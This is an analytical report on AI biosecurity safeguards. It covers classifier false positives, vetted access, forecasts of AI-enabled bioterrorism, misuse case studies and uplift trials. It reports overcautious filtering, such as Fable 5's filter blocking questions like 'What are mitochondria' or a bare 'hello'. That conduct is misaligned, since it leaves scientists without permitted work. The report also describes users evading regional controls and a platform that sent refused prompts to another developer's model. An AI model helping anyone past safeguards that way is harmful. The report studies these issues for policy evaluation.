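In published tests, the 2025 chemical filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam set but 26% of a harder, graduate-level set. It also blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude had already refused. Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer questions, so Sharma and colleagues expected such errors to become rarer as models improved. The newer probe may not have helped, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did.

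Anthropic reported that after it retrained a filter on variations of known attacks in one exercise, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Before the launch of Opus 4, the new filter also blocked 72.3% of the items in a test of practical virology, even though the test leaves out some clearly hazardous material. Anthropic treated that as a measure of how well the filter covered harmful subjects, but the same filter might also block a virologist trying to find out why an experiment had failed.

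The complaints grew much louder in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. When this model's filter fires, the system sends the request to a weaker Claude model instead of refusing it. The technology site Silicon Canals reported that the question "What are mitochondria" went to the weaker model, as did questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter fired at the start of nearly every session on his account, once when he had typed only "hello". The "hello" case looks more like a malfunction than a policy. The mitochondria case followed from a decision by Anthropic, which thought the new models were so capable in science that blocking only questions explicitly close to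 weapons was no longer enough.

That decision undermines much of the case for calling biology a narrow subject. A filter has to block only a small part of biology when a model can give an attacker little help beyond explicit weapons instructions. As the model gets better at research, its answers to more ordinary research questions could help an attacker, which makes biology more like cybersecurity.

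In August Anthropic narrowed the filter. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and that the change cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. Such a large cut suggests that most of the earlier handovers had been unnecessary, though the figure isn't a false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5, and that Fable 5 therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

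OpenAI's users have similar complaints. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described more than a year of unpredictable refusals of routine biology tasks and considered cancelling their subscription. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict research to prevent disease. Posts like these come from people who have had trouble, so they can't show how common it is. But if three developers' models treat the same vaccine question differently, that suggests the boundary is harder to write down than the treaty's list of chemicals implies.

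### Access for vetted scientists

Developers' main remedy is to exempt customers they have vetted from their filters. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it offered targeted exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It continued to monitor them and could turn the filters back on. An attacker could still steal an exempt customer's credentials, but Anthropic considered this unlikely and paid outside firms to watch for leaks.

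OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists, to vetted developers of biological defences and to selected US government and allied partners. Early users include a company that screens DNA orders, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines. Developers from any country can apply.

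Vetting suits biology fairly well because most professional biologists belong to an institution that a developer can look up, but it suits students and small laboratories less well. The writer on OpenAI's forum argued that scientists in Brazil and other countries already have less access to computing, software and reagents, and that broad restrictions add another barrier. A scheme that starts from existing relationships will tend to favour well-connected institutions.

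### Whether ease of filtering set the priority

By its own account, Anthropic started from the danger of weapons misuse and promised to protect against it before it had a filter that could withstand a determined attacker. The company recalled that when it committed to the ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". Sharma and colleagues describe their research as part of keeping that promise. The order of events is on the public record, though Anthropic could have misremembered its motives.

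The technique gives little reason to choose biology, since Anthropic said it "can be adapted to any topic". The company launched with biology even though chemical weapons would probably have been easier, because a treaty already listed the chemicals and a working prototype classifier existed.

Fable 5 is the strongest evidence against the idea that developers focus on biology because it is easy to filter. When biology became hard to filter without blocking legitimate users, Anthropic initially blocked almost the whole subject and accepted the complaints. A developer that cared mainly about ease would have relaxed the filter or relied on monitoring. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with cybersecurity, but still extended its stricter safeguards to that subject in a general-purpose model in March 2026 (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

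Ease of filtering did affect the safeguard's form and timing. However worried Anthropic was about biology, it could not have deployed a filter that refused 44% of traffic, so it had to wait until the refusal rate fell. Difficulty of filtering may also be why fraud and influence operations have no comparable filter, but it does not explain why Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for them, when Google DeepMind has one for manipulation.

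Developers may avoid setting thresholds they don't know how to meet, in which case the ease of filtering would indirectly influence the priority they give to biological weapons. Anthropic made its commitment before it had a robust filter, which is evidence against this, though one company's decision can't settle the question for the industry.

The filters may also stay on partly because Anthropic would gain little by removing them. When a filter adds about 1% to computing and refuses one query in 2,000, the company has little commercial reason to remove it from an older model, even if new evidence suggests that the model was never dangerous. Anthropic has a stronger incentive to remove the filter from Fable 5, because it stops people from using the company's best public model for drug development, and Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

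## Forecasts of biological attack and the argument from expected harm

A filter that blocks legitimate drug research has to prevent a lot of harm to be worthwhile. In its September 2025 post, Anthropic argued from expected harm, classing AI-assisted biological attacks as low-probability, high-impact scenarios. Organisations commonly rank risks this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to weight each risk's impact by its likelihood and divide their effort accordingly. Organisations can often estimate likelihood from past events, but no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of one.

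The strongest version of the argument from expected harm rests on contagion. Most weapons do their damage where they are used, but a contagious virus keeps spreading after the attack and can't be recalled. Covid-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths in three years, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). If a model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that deadly by one in 10,000, it would add 2,000 expected deaths a year. Few ordinary crimes a chatbot might help with could do as much harm, even if they happened every day.

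In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Amodei worried that many people may be malicious enough to commit mass murder but lack the ability, and that one of them would eventually use an easy method if AI provided it. Axios reported that when it privately asks other AI leaders what worries them most, almost all name a pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop.

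### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify the argument. It reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

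The forecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI models had gained some ability. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Scenario | Probability in 2028 |
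|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The forecast falls to 0.4% from 1.25%, not 1.5%, and that reduction requires more than a filter. The experts assumed that frontier models would have to be proprietary, that developers would protect them against jailbreaks, and that major economies would make DNA suppliers check customers and orders. The combined figure doesn't show how much a developer could reduce the risk alone.

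Most of the experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, soon after the survey. The forecasters' 1.5% risk estimate was for a world in which models had that ability by early 2026. Some may have pictured faster progress in every kind of AI in that world, so we cannot attribute the full increase in risk to chatbots that answer virology questions, or conclude that the risk has already risen to 1.5%.

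A later survey gives a more direct reason for doubt. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question after o3 had passed the test, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The panels differed, and new safeguards may have kept the later estimate down, but the later panel evidently did not treat the test result as proof that the risk had grown fivefold.

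Both surveys covered "human-caused" outbreaks, a term that includes laboratory accidents, as Parry and colleagues explain. If the first panel understood the term the same way, part of its 0.3% estimate reflects accidents rather than attacks.

### Turning the forecasts into expected deaths

If the epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the minimum in the question, the increase of 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. If we assume a value of $10 million per life, those deaths are equivalent to a loss of $12 billion a year. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage would add the same expected loss only if AI raised its yearly probability by 12 percentage points.

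The next table shows the same calculation with other assumptions. The average of 2.5 million deaths comes from Righetti. The increase of 0.4 points is the later panel's response to a hypothetical trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks.

| Assumption | Added probability per year | Deaths per epidemic | Added expected deaths per year | Value | Added yearly probability of a $100 billion cyberattack needed to match |
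|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, minimum toll | 1.2 points | 100,000 | 1,200 | $12 billion | 12 points |
| First survey, average toll | 1.2 points | 2.5 million | 30,000 | $300 billion | Impossible; it would take three extra attacks every year |
| Later survey, fivefold uplift, minimum toll | 0.4 points | 100,000 | 400 | $4 billion | 4 points |
| Later survey, fivefold uplift, average toll | 0.4 points | 2.5 million | 10,000 | $100 billion | 100 points |

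The expected harm from biological attacks is far greater than that from cyberattacks if a typical epidemic kills millions. If the death toll stays near the minimum, a fairly modest change in the chance of a huge cyberattack reverses the ranking. Placing a higher value on each life increases the expected harm from biological attacks relative to cyberattacks, while counting deaths caused by a cyberattack, for example through failures at hospitals, would increase the expected harm from cyberattacks.

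Comparing one epidemic with one enormous cyberattack also understates cyber harm relative to biological harm, because most cyber damage comes from many smaller attacks. At the minimum toll, the expected harm from cyber would exceed that from biology if AI added more than $12 billion a year to total cybercrime losses, even without a $100 billion attack. The same is true of fraud. At the average toll, AI would have to add more than $300 billion a year.

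These sums measure how much harm AI adds, but a developer deciding where to put its safeguards also needs to know how much harm each one would prevent. When the biological filter is already strong, another hour of work might prevent more harm in cybersecurity, even if biology is the greater danger. David Manheim, a researcher on large-scale risks, told Transformer that the vast majority of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. For example, US law still did not require companies to screen DNA orders in early 2026.

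### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti, a GovAI researcher who also worked on the first survey, has published a more detailed estimate of a narrower risk. It covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by individuals or groups of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. His model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus spreads, and the likely death toll.

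He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The results assume no new safeguards, and 90% ranges are in brackets.

| | Without this help | With this help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
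| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability only sevenfold, because Righetti assumed that most of the newly capable people would be less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. The extra 12,000 expected deaths represent a loss of about $100 billion at $8.75 million a life, a value based on US government guidance. If AI also helped attackers find a new virus, he estimated the total at about 52,000 expected deaths a year.

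Multiplying the central estimates gives a larger increase of 22,500 (0.9% of 2.5 million). Righetti ran many simulations and reported the median result. The average would be more appropriate for a ranking by expected harm, and it would probably be higher because a few simulations produce very large tolls. The average toll also depends on such extremes. Most of the estimates he considered are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

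Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The median for the whole group rose from 2,000 expected deaths to 8,000, but the experts' median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft first, which may have drawn their answers towards his. The field is also small. The reviewers included Rocco Casagrande, whose firm tested Anthropic's models in 2023, and Emily Soice, who led the report on the MIT classroom exercise, worked on the first survey. But Righetti also sought disagreement, and one of his reviewers was Kathleen Vogel, who had written "Phantom menace or looming danger?", a book on biological risk.

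Righetti thought the risk without AI help was well below other public health priorities, and that the added risk from AI would justify targeted safeguards but not an overreaction. His view supports a narrow filter like the one Anthropic launched with Opus 4 much more than the filter that initially blocked almost all biology on Fable 5.

His reasoning also applies mainly to contagious pathogens. He calculated that non-contagious agents would cause more than 1,000 expected deaths a year only if there were over ten attacks a year that each killed more than 100 people. A large anthrax attack could kill far more, but he thought only a group with considerable resources could carry one out. The expected-harm argument for filtering questions is therefore weaker for toxins than for epidemic viruses, though developers put both under the same biological threshold.

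### A survey that puts biology and cyber together

Saeri and colleagues ran the survey of 272 AI experts that Axios described in July. They conducted it in late 2025 as a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks from AI and estimated how likely each was to cause a catastrophe within five years.

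But the study does not separate biological risks from cyber risks. Its category "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. The top-ranked category, dangerous capabilities, includes both weapons development and cyber-offence. Experts worried only about cyberattacks could therefore have given the same answers as those worried only about biological attacks.

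The definition of catastrophe makes the results even harder to use for this purpose. It includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a civilisational scale, so a financial collapse in which nobody died and a pandemic that killed two million people would both qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these levels of harm may not be equivalent.

If organisations and governments added no further AI safeguards, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. They put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and false information was among the five most severe. With practical safeguards, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12% each. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10%.

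These estimates are much higher than those of the biosecurity forecasters. Spread evenly over five years, 12% is about 2.5% a year, and it covers only part of the danger from AI. Even with safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 71% likely. The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but the calculation suggests that many participants' estimates were on the high side across the whole list. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

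The Delphi study supports giving weapons and cyberattacks a high priority, but it doesn't support putting biological weapons above cyberattacks. False information also ranked in the top five, which is a reason to question safety frameworks that have no threshold for manipulation.

### The record of biological terrorism

Sceptics can point out that biological terrorism has killed very few people. Righetti cites a count in which attacks between 1970 and 2019, mostly involving anthrax, salmonella or ricin, killed nine people. Five of the nine died from the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. The total averages one death every five or six years, whereas the first survey implies that AI could add 1,200 a year.

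Money and skill have not been enough to bring about a catastrophic biological attack. By one estimate, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical, sarin, and killed only 14 people because the cult failed to spread it effectively. Universities in the United States award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet attacks by biologists are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people with the skills to use a biological weapon do not necessarily want to use one. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because an epidemic would also kill their own supporters.

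A chatbot that teaches laboratory skills could raise the risk of a biological attack even if motive is the main obstacle, because motive and ability can affect each other. Someone who expects a year of work and almost certain failure will probably choose another weapon, but might reconsider if an attack became easier. Righetti reports that some experts thought Aum Shinrikyo might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to it. In his model, raising either the graduates' success rate or their willingness to try had a limited effect, while raising both had a much larger one.

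Failed attempts may also be a weaker guide to future attacks than they seem. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that tacit knowledge, practical skill normally learned by doing, is a dependable barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make explosives. His case shows that a determined individual can learn difficult laboratory work, although making explosives is different from growing a virus.

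Public records also miss some attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin.

We would also expect a clean record if the forecasts are right. With a yearly probability of 0.3%, the chance of no such epidemic in 50 years is about 86%. Even at 1.5%, it would be 47%. We therefore cannot use the last half-century to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from zero, and it is weak evidence about the risk in a world with much more capable AI. It is evidence against the view that attacks were already likely before chatbots existed.

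### How far to trust the forecasts

Because biological attacks are rare, forecasters have hardly anything to check their estimates against. Peppin and colleagues judged at the end of 2024 that research on AI and biological risk was young and often speculative. Surveys since then have made the estimates more explicit, but the evidence behind them is not much firmer. Righetti says that people struggle to tell a one-in-100-year event from a one-in-10,000-year event without a long series of observations. Mistaking one for the other changes an estimate of expected harm by a factor of 100.

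The forecasters disagree widely. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that is 5 expected deaths a year at the lower figure and 1,000 at the higher.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports earlier forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. Specialists gave this a 1.22% chance by 2030, and superforecasters gave it 0.25%. The specialists' estimate works out at 0.18% a year, more than half the 0.3% that the median expert in the first survey gave to all human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths. If both figures were right, most such epidemics would kill at least 80 million people, which is hard to believe. The panels and years differed, but the comparison suggests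 that people asked about very rare events don't adjust their answers enough for the size of the event.

A small probability of an enormous toll can dominate an estimate of expected harm. If an epidemic that killed 80 million people had a 0.18% chance of occurring each year, it would account for 144,000 expected deaths annually, 120 times the 1,200 in the worked example. At the superforecasters' 0.04%, it would account for 32,000. A company that wants biology to rank first, or a critic who wants the opposite, can therefore get that result by choosing whether to include the extreme cases.

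Forecasters have a mixed record on questions that can be checked. The first panel expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists in written tests, and the later one expected models to help novices more in the laboratory than a 2025 trial found. Parry and colleagues asked 65 of the later panel's forecasters to estimate the risk again after they had learned the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters do respond to evidence, though one trial changed their overall view only slightly.

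Defenders of the argument reply that uncertainty is no reason to treat the risk as zero. If the true probability is equally likely to be a tenth of the central estimate or ten times it, the average is about five times the central estimate, so uncertainty raises the expected harm. A developer that waited for precise probabilities might also not have them until after an attack.

Ranking dangers by expected harm can put almost any imagined disaster at the top of the list if someone gives it a large enough toll, so a developer needs some evidence for each step from its model to the harm. Biological attack has more of that evidence than most speculative dangers. Natural pandemics show how many people a virus can kill, scientists have made viruses in laboratories, and models now answer hard virology questions. Forecasters have the least evidence about whether an attacker would want to cause an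 epidemic and whether a model would make the difference in practice.

### Harms that are already happening

Critics can accept the forecasts and still object to prioritizing biological weapons. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and privacy violations already hurt people every day, while the 1,200 deaths are an average over possible futures. Even the 1.5% forecast implies no epidemic in roughly 99 years out of 100. Safeguards against frequent harms are also easier to improve, because a developer can see whether complaints and losses fall, whereas nobody may ever know whether a biological filter prevented an attack.

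A defender of expected harm will say that a person who might die in an epidemic matters as much as a person robbed by a fraudster today. Large disasters may also deserve more weight than their average toll suggests. An epidemic can overwhelm hospitals, close schools and damage economies, and Righetti's headline figures leave these effects out. A society can also usually cope with a thousand separate frauds more easily than with one event that does the same total harm.

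That reply is reasonable for frauds that cost money, but much weaker for harms with no agreed monetary value, such as the sexual abuse of a child. A ranking by dollars or deaths will put such harms low because neither measures them well.

The objection is also stronger when safeguards compete for the same resources. Anthropic's newest filter needs little computing power, so running it takes little away from work on fraud. Skilled investigators and testers are scarcer, and those working on viruses are unavailable for other work. Expected harm can justify extensive biological safeguards, but not neglecting a frequent harm that a company could reduce with few resources.

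### Five biology cases from 2026

Evidence from actual use is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas of harm include biological misuse, cyber operations, fraud and influence campaigns. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and said they were not typical misuse.

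Five of the case studies concern biology. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, one researcher asked Claude to help write a grant proposal for work that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and more dangerous. Other cases involved bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), and venoms and toxins that do not spread between people. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and other AI companies what it had found.

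Anthropic did not allege that any of these researchers meant to cause harm. Scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous in order to develop vaccines and treatments, and a terrorist would be unlikely to put a plot in a grant proposal. But the users had got around the controls that keep Claude out of certain regions, and McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that they also took other steps to disguise the purpose of their research. Anthropic thinks sophisticated actors use the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". However, a scientist in a blocked country who only wanted a better research assistant might also have hidden what they were doing.

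The cases barely change the estimated probability of an attack. Nobody has reported that any of them led to a weapon, and they involved people described as researchers, whereas the first biological thresholds and Righetti's model focus on less skilled attackers. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and the cases fit better with that view.

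They are also few. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Selected case studies and banned accounts are different units, so comparing their numbers shows little. In any case, the argument from expected harm already accepts that cyber misuse is far more common.

The chikungunya case shows a weakness in the calculation. Anthropic blocked the request but later discovered that the researchers were using a third-party platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another developer's model. If that model gave an equally useful answer, Anthropic's filter prevented nothing. The first survey's low figure of 0.4% was for a scenario in which all frontier models were protected and checks on DNA orders were compulsory, so one developer's filter cannot account for the whole reduction.

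## Uplift trials and whether biology is ranked first because it can be measured

Forecasts of biological attack rest on a guess about how much a model would help someone in practice. Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who do not, are meant to measure that help. Critics also cite such tests as a reason to doubt that biology should rank first. Their streetlight explanation is that biology gets the thresholds and filters because it is easy to measure. The questions have right answers, experts can take the same test, and a company can publish the score in every system card. Nobody has a comparable score for the damage done by scams or by a slow loss of trust in elections.

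The charge that biology is ranked first because it can be measured applies best to the simplest biological tests. More realistic tests are slow, expensive and hard to interpret, and they have also shown less uplift. With models from mid-2025, researchers measured a large benefit on written questions but a small or uncertain one in laboratory work.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, one of the groups that advised Anthropic on its threat model, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether a model can help when an experiment goes wrong, as an experienced colleague would. The test has 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Many include images, and SecureBio tried to make the answers impossible to look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, as Ho and Berg report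 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), a critique published by the research institute Epoch AI.

The experts' score looks poor partly because the marking is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists between four and ten statements and that the person or model must identify every correct one. A blind guess would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

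In 2025 the leading model beat 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own fields. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

Ho and Berg consider this the most informative of the three public tests that developers use most. Another, from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes questions made by planting errors in published protocols, but a real attacker could read the correct protocol. The third tests hazardous knowledge, often with questions that resemble a science quiz. A low score on any of these tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is much harder to interpret, because answering a question about a failed experiment is different from helping a beginner carry out a successful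 one.

### Planning exercises

The RAND and OpenAI experiments of early 2024 tested whether models help people plan an attack. Neither found a statistically significant uplift. RAND randomly assigned 45 people with varied experience of biology and language models to groups with either the internet alone or the internet and a model. OpenAI recruited 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and gave some of them GPT-4. Peppin and colleagues note that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in both experiments. The results are now mainly of historical interest because later models contain far more biological knowledge.

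Anthropic's trials with its Claude 4 models gave a different result. Participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. People with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

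Outsiders can't tell how much higher a score must be to indicate danger. Anthropic expressed total uplift as a multiple of the internet group's performance, which it put at 25%, but did not publish the marking scheme. Ho and Berg point out that a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%, and that Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. They accept that some secrecy keeps dangerous information from attackers, but the range of possible scores would not help an attacker, and readers need it to interpret the result.

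The trial still gave Anthropic a better reason for caution than a quiz would have. It compared people who had the model with people who had the most accessible alternative, and it covered a whole plan. Anthropic called such exercises "imperfect proxies" because a real attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, reported the largest benefit from using models in February 2026. They gave eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one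 computing task each, with or without models.

Participants with models could choose among several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues describe these novices as 4.16 times as accurate overall as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Average accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, a ratio of about 3.4.

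On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices had ample time, so the novices' higher score with models is less impressive than it sounds. The novices' scores come from only ten people, but the gap between the two conditions is large, and each person worked under both, so differences in ability can't easily explain it.

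Models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%. The study therefore measured people's skill at using models as well as the models' knowledge. Uplift could grow as people get more practice, even if the models stay the same.

Models did not help on every task. In a long virology problem, novices with models scored 53.4% and novices without them scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups had received the key published paper, so neither had to find it. Errors in the instructions and some refusals by models make this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information quickly.

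Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse goes too far for real-time classifiers, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4, the first Claude model to have them. The participants were also answering test questions rather than pursuing a weapons project.

### Novices in a laboratory

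In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, so the model had little room to improve their results. Anthropic thought this suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. But the procedures were fairly basic, and eight people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

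In September 2025 the company announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This is almost certainly the randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They list the Forum and Sentinel Bio among their funders and thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies for help with design and operations. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

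Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers turned off.

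Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

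| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence: forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core sequence: actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells: all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells: participants who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference on the core sequence was not significant, but a significant result was very unlikely with only nine successes in total. This trial was too hard to show uplift, after a pilot that had been too easy. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models reducing success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

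Other measures favoured the group with models. Its members grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and put the probability that models helped at all at about 85%.

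The upper end of that interval is the most useful result for policy because it means mid-2025 models are unlikely to have more than tripled an average novice's chance of completing such a task. A persistent attacker might do better than an average volunteer who can work only during study hours. But the participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

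Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle equipment. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used models more did no better at growing cells.

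### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that the novices lacked practical skills. If so, better chatbots might change little until novices learned those skills. But the models may also have given bad advice, which newer models could correct. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

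*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. The researchers focused on choosing which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, the original trial recorded 56 as asking for the correct ones. Only 12 then completed the DNA task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

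The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. Counting only those 29, the success rate in the practical part was up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

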